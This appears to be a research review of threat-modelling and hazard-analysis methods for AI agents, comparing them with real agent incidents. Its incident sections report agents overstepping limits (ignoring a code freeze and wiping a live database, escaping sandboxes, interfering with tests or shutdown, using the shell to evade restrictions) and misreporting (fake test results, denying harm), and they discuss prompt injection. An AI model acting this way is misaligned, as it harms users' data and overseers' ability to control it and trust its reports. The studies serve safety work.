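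The researchers searched for threat-modelling methods suited to AI, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods. The AI-as-a-Service framework builds on STRIDE. ADMIn groups attacks by whether they target the data, the model or its inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds elements such as prompts and pre-trained models to the data-flow diagram, and its software draws on public catalogues of threats.

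The researchers applied all three and compared the results with a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The list comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. One of its risks did not apply to this system, which left nine:

| Risk on OWASP's list | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
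| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned data or models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runaway use of computing resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| Leaked system instructions | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

Excessive agency means that a model has too much authority to act without enough supervision, for example to delete records or send emails. It may be the most important item on the list for anyone designing an agent, but three methods intended for AI systems missed it. Their catalogues concentrate on attacks against a model and its inputs, and an analyst who works through a catalogue will mostly find the threats it lists. The methods also missed supply-chain threats, such as a compromised software library, which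 none of the three catalogues included.

OWASP's list is an imperfect measure because it contains categories that security specialists consider important, not failures of this particular system. A method therefore gets no credit for finding a real threat outside the list. The researchers also had to decide which threats matched which category, and they left out doubtful matches. Because the study covered only one system, we cannot tell whether the methods would miss the same things in others.

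Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods on seven points, such as usefulness and effort. They had not used the methods. ThreatFinderAI received the highest average rating on every point, perhaps because it was the only one with software. All three methods did worst on threats that involve people as well as technology. Before adopting any of them, the developers wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing task-tracking system.

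One developer wrote about leaks through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". This is modest evidence that a team can learn something new about its own product from an analysis, but it doesn't show how likely the leak was or whether the team acted on it.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

In a larger comparison, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 published security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The frameworks include government guidance, catalogues of attacks, and Narajala and Narayan's threat model for agents. For each threat, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

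To draft the list of threats, the researchers wrote an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems, then had a language model look for threats to each part and explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which the researchers organised under 193 headings in nine categories. According to the abstract, "domain experts" validated the threats, but the method section describes an initial review by one certified professional.

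Some entries would help a designer of almost any agent. One is approval fatigue, in which people receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Another is an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the agent is about to modify a production database directly. Other entries are too vague to count as threats. Five headings, including "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", receive no more than minimal guidance from any framework.

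The highest-ranked framework, OWASP's list of risks for agents, scored at least 2 on 65.3% of the threats, compared with 62.2% for the threat model by Narajala and Narayan and 6.2% for the lowest-ranked framework. OWASP's list offered a direct remedy for only 14.5% of the threats.

The abstract also includes the claim that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which contradicts the paper's own results. A framework's overall coverage is the average of its coverage in the nine categories, weighted by the number of threats in each, so a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover at least 65.3% of some category. The table of category scores confirms the contradiction. OWASP's list has an average score of 2.16 for identity and provenance, so it must cover at least 58% of the threats in that category, even if every threat it covered scored 3 and all the others scored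 1. A chart caption has a weaker claim, that no category gets meaningful guidance from a majority of the frameworks, which may be what the abstract was meant to convey.

The 65.3% figure measures how far a framework overlaps with a list of threats that a language model drafted. It is not a hit rate, meaning the share of later failures that an analysis had listed. Most of the threats may never occur, and Nguyen and colleagues state that the entries do not necessarily correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities. The instructions to the model also put older frameworks at a disadvantage by steering it away from the threats that those frameworks were written to cover.

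### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis involves many repetitive judgements, so it is natural to give some of them to a language model. But a model can produce a long, fluent list without understanding the system, and most of the studies do little to test whether it did understand.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but they give no accuracy figure, even for the sixth of their examples that they set aside for testing. One model's error on validation examples was up to three times its error on training examples, which they acknowledge is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorised its training examples. An accuracy figure would have measured only how well the models reproduced the dataset's labels, not whether those labels were right or complete for a real agent.

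*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) contains more thorough tests. It describes an STPA tool in which ordinary software controls the form of the analysis and a language model supplies the content. For every command, the software creates one slot for each of the four ways the command could be unsafe. The model must either fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. This avoids unexplained blanks like those in the table for the coding agent. If the model leaves a controller or command out of the control structure, however, the software can't make up for the omission because it creates no slots for the missing item.

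The number of unsafe control actions listed depended heavily on the model. Five models analysed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The totals were mostly stable when the researchers repeated the runs with the four models other than GPT-4o, so chance does not explain the gap. But the longer list may just divide the same hazards more finely. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o for their hiking app, so another model might well have given them a very different number.

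The researchers also applied the tool to itself. They had already done an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools in general and derived eight principles for running one, such as logging every call to the model and treating the system description as untrusted input. They then tested whether language models would arrive at the same principles by analysing the tool's design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together arrived at all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini arrived at three. The researchers used keyword patterns to check whether an analysis contained a principle. In 13 analyses of the braking system, where the principles should not appear, the patterns produced one false match.

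The models' instructions already contained the principles, so the test does not fully separate discovering a hazard from repeating a rule. It is therefore weak evidence that a strong model can find whatever a human analyst would. The weaker pair did better without the principles, mentioning six of the eight in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs, which suggests that even these models can find some of the hazards unaided. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models mentioned all eight only when their instructions included every principle. The researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under more controlled conditions.

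The strong pair also analysed a second tool, an assistant that reviews code changes. Its description did not mention logging, fixed model versions or prompt injection, yet the models again arrived at all eight principles. This makes it less likely that hints in the first tool's description had led them to the principles, but their instructions still included the principles.

Instructions had a clearer effect in another experiment, which used 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations or missing categories of unsafe control action. A separate set of 21 principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The principles are instructions to avoid much the same mistakes that the test penalises. The result is useful evidence that models follow such instructions, but it doesn't show that they find more of the hazards that matter.

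### The checks that are missing

Studies usually validate their results by comparing one list with another, such as OWASP's ten risks or a set of principles. This can expose a gap, as it did for excessive agency, but it cannot detect a failure that both lists omit. The formal check by Doshi and colleagues has a similar limit, because it could find only leaks that fitted their definition.

Many of the analysts were also testing an approach they had designed or adapted themselves. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues instead applied other people's methods, and their study had the least favorable result.

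To measure how well an analysis predicts failures, a team would have to save its list of hazards before launch and have someone else compare it with what later went wrong. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a match, because otherwise a broad entry like the coding agent's one about shell commands would match a large share of all possible failures. They would also have to count the entries that never came true, because a list of 1,159 hazards is likely to include many later failures simply because it is long.

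It is difficult to decide whether two entries describe the same hazard. The first version of the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found no agreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers. The researchers then tried matching entries by shared words and by similarity of meaning. For most kinds of entry, matching by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than matching by words. A hit rate could vary just as much depending on how entries are matched.

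A cheaper experiment would be to give several teams the same design and have some use STPA, some use STRIDE, and some just discuss what could go wrong. This would show how closely teams using the same method agree, and what a formal method adds to an ordinary discussion. Carlucci and colleagues expect teams to differ, but they report only their own analysis.

To show that listing a hazard prevents harm, researchers would have to record which design changes a team made because of the analysis and whether those changes later stopped a failure. Neither experiment would do this. The closest evidence in these studies is the seven developers' ratings, which measure only their opinions of a report.

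## How well have these methods predicted failures outside AI?

Engineers in other fields have used hazard analysis for decades, so they can sometimes compare an analysis with what later went wrong. There is fairly good evidence that STPA can find real design flaws that other reviews missed. The evidence on what share of failures it finds is much weaker, because published accounts rarely give the numbers needed to calculate it.

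### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of actual failures that the analysis predicted. Suppose an analysis of a new product lists 40 scenarios. Over the next year the product fails in 10 ways, and 6 of these match a scenario on the list. The hit rate is 6/10, or 60%.

Ten failures are too few to estimate precisely what share of failures the method finds. Even if the failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

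The hit rate also does not account for the length of the list. If the six failures matched six different scenarios, the other 34 did not happen that year. Some of those may happen later, and the team may have prevented others, so they are not necessarily false alarms. The team can often tell by checking whether the flaw is in the design, since a flaw can be real even if nothing has triggered it yet. Still, longer lists take longer to review. If a second analysis listed 400 scenarios and matched 8 of the failures, its hit rate would be 80%, but the team would have to read ten times as many entries to catch two more failures.

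Vague entries, such as the one about shell commands in the coding-agent study, also inflate the hit rate. Researchers can detect this by mixing the system's ten failures with ten from an unrelated product and asking judges to match all twenty to the list without knowing which are which. If the judges match five of the unrelated failures, matching six of the system's own is weak evidence that the list predicted them.

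### Before or after the event

A list of hazards recorded before the failures happened avoids hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Knowing the outcome also makes hazard analysis easier, because an analyst who knows that an outage began with a wrong measurement knows which of several hundred commands to examine and in which context.

A compromise is to run a blind analysis after the failure, giving analysts only documents written before it and not telling them what went wrong. This removes most of the hindsight, but whoever chose the system may have picked it because it failed in an interesting way.

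Software companies often skip these precautions. *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post about reliability from Surfing Complexity, describes how they judge an investment by how many past incidents it would have prevented. If it would have prevented 20% of them, people expect about a 20% improvement. The post recommends thinking of reliability work as improving the odds instead. Past incidents are also a poor sample of future ones, since the company has usually fixed their causes.

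### Failures that never happen

Fixing problems that an analysis predicted can make the analysis look less accurate, because the prevented failures never enter the record. Suppose the team in the example fixed some of the 40 scenarios before launch, and five of those would otherwise have caused failures. Without the fixes there would have been 15 failures, 11 of which the analysis had listed (73%). The record contains only 10 failures, 6 of which it had listed (60%).

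If a team fixed everything its analysis listed, the hit rate would be zero, because any failure that still occurred would be one the analysis had missed. A low hit rate can therefore come from a bad analysis or from a good one that the team acted on. Counting every fixed scenario as a prevented failure would overstate how many failures the analysis prevented, because many of those scenarios would never have happened and testing might have caught others.

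### Google's record with STPA

Google has published more than most software companies about its use of STPA. It first used the method in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). In an early pilot, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. In a 2021 account, Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, judged that the analysis, if done up front, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" (quoted in Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*).

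This is the company's own retrospective judgement. To calculate a hit rate, we would need to know the total number of major incidents, because four would be remarkable out of five but not out of forty. The judgement also assumes that the engineers would have fixed the defects in time and that the fixes would have worked.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes an outage at Google. The company has a program that lowers an internal service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021, the program received wrong information about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. It delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone that the change was pending. When the new quota took effect, it caused a significant outage.

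STPA describes this outage well. Bad feedback caused the unsafe command, which lowered a quota below what the service needed. The system then stayed in a hazardous state for weeks because the engineers had no feedback about it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the bad-feedback scenario "quickly jumped out" when engineers analysed the program.

They don't say that the analysis came before the outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same outage, with a delay of 30 days, and says Google has used STPA to analyse several such outages. The analysis therefore probably came afterwards. If so, the case shows that STPA can explain the outage, but we would also expect the explanation to seem obvious in hindsight.

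Google's later work is more relevant to prediction. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, engineers had analysed some of the company's most complex systems by December 2024. Each analysis took some engineer-weeks. The engineers found hundreds of scenarios before any of them led to an outage, and dealt with them through quick fixes and planned redesign. The article gives no estimate of how many scenarios would have caused an outage, and no count of outages the analyses missed.

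### Seven flaws in a system nobody had built

The best-documented case is a system for showing road closures on Google Maps, which engineers analysed while it was still a design document. Theo Klein recalls in Google's 2025 podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that everyone who looked at the design had approved it.

The system would regularly receive a file of all current closures. It would compare each new file with the previous one and add any new closures to the map. Suppose a street closes for a parade, the closure appears in the second file, and the attempt to add it to the map fails. The third file also contains the closure, so the system finds nothing new when it compares the two files and never tries again. Google Maps then sends drivers down the closed street.

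The design assumed that the previous file matched the map. The engineers found this flaw by asking why the system might fail to add a closure that belonged there. They found about three flaws in the first hour and a half, and the developers asked for another session. In total, five engineers spent about 27 hours, including the time to rewrite the design, and found seven flaws after examining roughly a fifth of the control structure. (The slides by Klein and colleagues give 26 hours.)

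In this case the analysis clearly came first, and anyone can check the parade flaw by following the logic of the design. This is strong evidence that STPA found a real flaw that reviewers had overlooked. The evidence that it prevented harm is weaker. According to the caption on one slide, an incident involving a missing road closure "never happened" because Google used STPA, but a test or an early complaint might have exposed the flaw first. Google also chose to tell this success story, and Klein describes himself as a former "STPA hater" who became a convert.

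Google's engineers also think they would have been less likely to find such flaws with a data-flow diagram. Klein says that comparing two files and applying the difference looks perfectly reasonable in such a diagram. Falzone and Treynor Sloss complain that diagrams with more than 100 elements are overwhelming and do not show what each component is responsible for. Holthaus says that data-flow diagrams do not distinguish commands from feedback, and that a typical control structure at Google has only 10 to 15 boxes. These criticisms are about finding outages, and Google did not test whether a security analyst using STRIDE would find fewer attacks.

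### A fertiliser plant and a hydrogen fire

A fairer test would give two methods the same system and compare both results with a real event. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes such a comparison, published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on its carbon dioxide removal system, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions but did not identify the need to close a seal-gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire during operation.

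An STPA team later analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. Its questions were answered using only material from before the plant opened. The team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, spent less than half as much time, and knew the plant less well. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes and corrective actions identified after the fire.

This is a blind analysis of a real industrial system by qualified people, so it is much better evidence than an analyst's claim that the fire was predictable. But Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and this is only one event. More importantly, the comparison used an incident that the HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on it.

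Suppose, for example, that a plant has 100 ways to fail. Method A finds 90 of them, the engineers fix all 90, and the other 10 cause incidents. Method B would have found only 50 of the 100, including five of those 10. If researchers now test both methods on the 10 incidents, B finds five and A finds none, although A is far better overall. The test does show that B would be a useful addition to A. The 436 HAZOP actions may likewise have prevented fires, and we do not know how many of those fires STPA would have predicted.

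Other comparisons may be biased against STPA. Leveson points out that they often match experienced HAZOP teams against teams new to STPA, and that the systems analyzed are often very simple. She wants more scientific comparisons, including of costs.

### Tests by regulators

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on two groups of experts from aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Brazil, along with NASA and the UN's aviation agency. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. They saw the safety events and weaknesses that had emerged in operation only after finishing their analysis, and then compared these with the results of both STPA and the standard assessments.

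The experts found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that independent teams using standard methods had overlooked. The list of key findings does not include how many events the experts found or missed. Like the fire, these events became known only after the standard assessments, so the same selection problem applies.

Most of the experts also believed that STPA would catch the automation problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew about the aircraft's two crashes. Thomas and Van Houdt mention that regulators and industry groups used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses, in some cases before receiving the findings of the accident investigations. Those cases are better evidence than analyses based on the findings, but they may still have followed the crashes.

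*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar exercise at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Fifty-nine staff members took part in seminars and workshops, and participants found real flaws in digital control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. They concluded that STPA would be a suitable complement to existing regulatory work. This sort of evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports a claim that STPA is superior.

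These results are less independent than they appear, because Thomas co-wrote the handbook, the account of Google's pilot, and both regulatory reports. The published record may also be incomplete. The aviation experts noted that a company has little reason to tell regulators about safety concerns it finds with a new method, because it might face more scrutiny and a longer certification process. Some of STPA's best results may therefore be confidential, and companies have no more reason to publish an analysis that missed something.

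The nuclear industry has also compared methods more broadly. According to Idaho National Laboratory, an industry research body called the Electric Power Research Institute evaluated five methods for digital controls, including FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA. The institute found no single method adequate for digital hazards, and worked with Sandia National Laboratories on a new one that combines ideas from STPA and fault trees.

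### How much depends on the analyst

A method's score depends partly on the team that applied it. The NRC participants wrote that the quality of a safety analysis depends on the competence of the people who perform it, and that the agency had no criteria for judging that competence. They also acknowledged that they didn't have a good understanding of what affects the quality of an STPA. The report also found that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results, but its main findings don't include a measure of that consistency.

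Even skilled engineers who work hard can fail to produce a good analysis. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project that spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were highly educated and experienced, but the project did not produce the expected results. An audit compared their work with an industry standard for performing STPA to decide whether the project should continue, change course or pause. The audit happened partly by luck and partly because an influential person inside the organisation understood STPA. Otherwise, the project might have continued unchecked.

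Training people is difficult too. Holthaus reports that participants in a two-day class struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. When Google later offered a three-day workshop on the full method, about half of those who registered came, and most who attended did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. According to the NRC report, people need practice on real projects with an experienced facilitator. Google's published successes came with expert help, so they don't show what a typical software team would achieve after reading the handbook.

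Researchers who study human error in nuclear plants have tested predictions more carefully. In a study that the NRC describes, several teams used different methods to predict how operators would perform tasks such as responding to a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Real crews then did the tasks in a simulator in Halden, Norway, and independent experts compared the predictions with what the crews did. A simulator avoids the problem of prevented failures, because nobody redesigns the plant between the prediction and the test.

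The predicted error probabilities varied, and Taylor reports in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA* that the study attributed part of the variation to weaknesses in how some methods handle the descriptive work that comes before the numbers. Analysts found it hard to understand how a scenario would unfold and what would make it difficult for the operators. Hazard analysis consists mostly of this descriptive work. A limitation of the study's design is that if each team uses a different method, it is hard to tell whether a bad prediction comes from the method or the team, so several teams need to use each method.

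Variation between analysts can also be useful. If each analyst independently finds 40% of the failures, two together will find 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and three will find 78%. Comparing two analysts' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one lists 20 real flaws, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's flaws, so if the two worked independently, the second analyst's 15 flaws are probably about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 30, of which the two found 25. But analysts with the same training and the same diagram tend to overlook the same things, so this method tends to underestimate how many flaws both missed.

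### What carries over to agents

Google's lesson about feedback should also apply to AI agents. Its engineers had thought carefully about how the program should adjust quotas, but much less about the information it received. A team building an agent can easily make the same mistake by concentrating on what the agent should do and giving little thought to how it would find out that an action had failed. The flaw in the road-closure system closely resembles one in the calendar agent, which may record Bob as notified even though the email never arrived.

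An early analysis would probably be inexpensive for AI agents too, at least for the tools, permissions and approval steps around the model. A team can follow the logic of those parts on paper, as Google's engineers did. Google's quota program reacted to bad information exactly as its designers intended, so an engineer could work out the result from the rules. Holthaus says STPA scenarios at Google can lead to the very lines of code responsible for a possible outage. In the language model itself, however, no particular lines of code are responsible for a mention of a medical appointment.

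Teams may also have less time to react to hazards in agents. Falzone and Treynor Sloss target hazards because a system can remain in a hazardous state for a long time before any loss, as one did for weeks before the quota outage. A team may have that kind of time to notice that an agent has excessive permissions, but an agent that has just put a diagnosis into an email to Bob may send it a second later.

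A hazard analysis that was correct when engineers wrote it can become wrong when the system changes. In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it. Leveson explains that everyone involved believed a runaway reaction was impossible, because earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with the liquid used to warm up the reactor. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests. A hazard analysis of an AI agent can become wrong in the same way when a team replaces the agent's model or adds a tool.

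A hit rate for fertiliser plants or map software would depend on how well people understood those systems, so it should not be assumed to hold for AI agents. The HAZOP team had decades of experience that nobody has with agents. There is also little evidence on how well these methods predict attacks. The NRC excluded cybersecurity from its project, and the fertiliser comparison and Google's examples concern failures without an adversary. An attacker can keep trying until they find a scenario the analyst missed, so even a method that had listed 90% of past accidents might offer much less protection against prompt injection.

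## What has gone wrong with agents in use, and why?

In 2026, four research groups published collections of agent failures. They defined "agent" and "failure" differently, so adding up their counts makes no sense. The definitions even affect basic conclusions, such as how much of the harm involved an attacker.

### Four collections of failures

ROGUE-AI, by Wang and colleagues, is the only one of the four that tests the causes given in incident reports. Language-model agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. Other agents then compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, a headline said that an agent had deleted the finished season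 of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for the rest of the study. In each, an action the agent chose caused the harm, and the researchers could recreate the situation without training a model. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which the agent's owner was malicious.

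Kumar and colleagues merged duplicates among 602 candidates to produce the 487 records in their Agent Incident Registry. One curator labelled the records, and a second person reviewed every label but could see the curator's choices. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. The registry includes 92 safety failures without an adversary, of which 87 harmed a real party. However, 44 of the 92 involve physical autonomous machines that do not run on a generative model, and only 38 involve generative systems that acted on their own.

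*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 reports of coding agents that lost, corrupted or leaked files on their users' computers. Of these reports, 205 are complaints posted on GitHub.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts failures from two public databases of AI incidents by what went wrong between the person and the agent. It uses a very broad idea of an agent, which includes a smart speaker that played loud music at 2 am in an empty flat. Of its 695 incidents, the 242 in which the agent led the task are the most relevant to agents that act through tools.

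| Collection | What it covers | Records | Records of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ROGUE-AI) | Language-model agents that act through tools, January 2025 to October 2026 | 199 | 72 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agents and autonomous machines, 2022 to September 2026 | 487 | 184 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Coding agents' use of files, February 2024 to March 2026 | 290 | 158 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | AI systems from chatbots to autonomous agents, up to June 2026 | 695 | All involve an actual failure or harm |

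### How much of the harm involved an attacker?

Of the 199 eligible incidents in ROGUE-AI, 72 caused harm in real use and 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. Another 28 come from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports.

The demonstrated attacks differ sharply from the incidents in the wild. Of the 89 demonstrations, 76 used prompt injection, compared with only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild. Sixty-two of those incidents had no attacker. The most common harm was data loss (32 incidents), followed by data disclosure and escapes from containment (10 each).

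Among the registry's records of generative systems that acted, 81 involved harm to a real party, and only 34 of those (42%) had no adversary, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners and count attack campaigns separately, whereas the registry has a category for misuse. The registry also goes back to 2022 and stops earlier in 2026 than ROGUE-AI does, and reports of failures without an attacker increased sharply that year. "Most harm has no attacker" is therefore a reasonable summary for agents whose owners mean well, but it has not been established for all uses of agents.

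Few prompt injections have been reported in the wild. This may be because attackers have had little reason to try them, because vendors fixed the flaws that researchers demonstrated, or because victims never noticed. The small number therefore doesn't show that prompt injection is harmless.

### The leading causes

Wang and colleagues give each incident one root cause. Four of them account for 61 of the 72 incidents in the wild:

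| Cause | Incidents | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | It acted on the wrong environment, database, path, recipient, account, amount or unit |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | It took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require |
| Goal overreach | 10 | It went beyond its scope to reach its goal, for example by interfering with tests or its own shutdown, or by breaking out of a sandbox |
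| Instruction disregard | 7 | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner, such as a ban on changes |

An agent had the wrong target when it misread the unit and transferred a fortune in cryptocurrency instead of the small amount it meant to send. Coding agents with unchecked authority published internal screenshots under employees' accounts.

When several causes fit, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, and they used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database without asking anyone counts under "wrong target", although a confirmation might have prevented the deletion. Therefore, 21 is the minimum number of incidents that a human process would have caught.

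Zhong and colleagues allow several causes per report and find responsibility spread more evenly. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or deleting more than the user asked. The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, contributed to 218. In 77 reports, the agent used the command line to get around a restriction that applied only to its other tools. The user's review contributed to 105, including 80 in which the user had approved all actions in advance. Prompt injection appears in 21 reports.

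These numbers would be very different if each report were assigned only one cause. In a case where an agent deletes too much, a filter fails to recognise the command, and the user has switched off confirmations, only the agent's mistake would be recorded, although a designer needs to know about all three causes.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues focus on what the user could see, stop or undo. They define 12 failure modes, including limited visibility, insufficient control and boundary violation. In a boundary violation, the agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. This occurred in 91 of the 242 incidents in which the agent led the task. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. All 12 modes also occurred when the user took part in each step, but in different forms. For example, limited visibility usually means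 that a chatbot user missed a single action, but with an autonomous agent it can mean that the user doesn't know which files the agent has been deleting.

### How reliable are ROGUE-AI's labels?

Two language models from different vendors labelled each incident using a written guide. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled the 134 incidents where any of their labels differed. Agreement between the first two, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and was highest on who the attacker was, if anyone.

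One of the researchers then read 30 random incidents and agreed with every attacker and root-cause label. This is encouraging, but the paper does not describe the check as blind, and an error rate of about 10% could still produce no disagreements in a sample of 30.

In a stricter check, GPT-5.6-luna relabelled the 72 incidents in the wild without seeing the existing labels. In 66 incidents, it agreed with the original label on whether there was an attacker. Even if the original "no attacker" label was wrong in all six others, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker. It agreed on the root cause in only 55, so the order of the two leading causes, 23 against 21, means very little. The check is also not fully independent, because the same model had settled the earlier disagreements.

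### Rebuilding the incidents

A report that an agent deleted a database often doesn't explain why it did so. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each report as a causal claim that an agent, given a certain task in an environment with a certain hazard (in their looser sense), takes an action that causes the harm.

To test the claim, language models build two offline copies of the situation, one with the hazard and a matched control that differs only in lacking it. In the rebuilt Replit incident, for example, the task is to fix a search function during a ban on changes. The program's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Ordinary software then inspects the final state to decide whether harm occurred, because agents' reports are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied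 the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), so the difference, τ, is about 18 percentage points.

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each version. Depending on the model, the agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

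The low figure for the controls mainly confirms that the researchers built them properly, since they checked before the experiment that even a deliberately reckless agent could not cause the harm there. The main finding is the 18% to 33%, which shows that current models often fail to avoid such a hazard. It is not a failure rate for everyday work, because every session counted in that range had a known hazard in the agent's path.

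Wang and colleagues also report that in the main runs, the five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Counting later attempts with older or weaker models, and with changes such as giving the agent more time or restoring a missing detail of the product, they reproduced the harm in 89%. No model reproduced the harm in the other twelve. That doesn't disprove the original reports, because most omit the conversation and tool results that led up to the harmful step.

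All five models caused more harm in replications without an attacker than in replications of prompt injection. Some other attacks were much more effective than prompt injection. When the user had installed a malicious or altered tool, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions.

To find out why agents took the harmful step, the researchers returned to that step in 208 harmful sessions, changed one thing, and let the same model choose again five times. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step or the pressure in the task at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning worked wherever they placed it, which suggests that the agent had not recognised the hazard. In 42, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent took the step again even when the hazard was stated directly. Some sessions had more than one cause, and others had none that the researchers could identify.

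Harm rates depended far more on the situation than on the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation, compared with 2% for differences between the five models. An older or much stronger model might still have behaved quite differently.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software. He had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

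The deletion depended on several features of the design. According to SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, Replit's apps used the same database for development and for live customer data. The agent could therefore destroy live data during development work. The freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent rather than a restriction in software, because the agent's commands still went through. Replit also had no mode in which a user could discuss plans with the agent without it being able to change anything.

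The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he tried it and got the data back. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent produced false test results and fake data as well. Many accounts include its statement that it had "panicked" after receiving empty query results, but that statement is poor evidence of the cause, since the agent was wrong about the recovery.

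Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and the company has since separated the two databases. In a reconstruction of the incident, the five models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied greatly by model, and GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 60 repeated sessions. The reconstruction is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what Replit's agent did, because it relies on a test program that recreates a table, whereas the public accounts describe unauthorised commands.

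### The DataTalks.Club course platform

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent deleted the system behind a different project, the course platform DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) attributes this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, describes a longer chain of events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

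The chain involves Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. It keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file", and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

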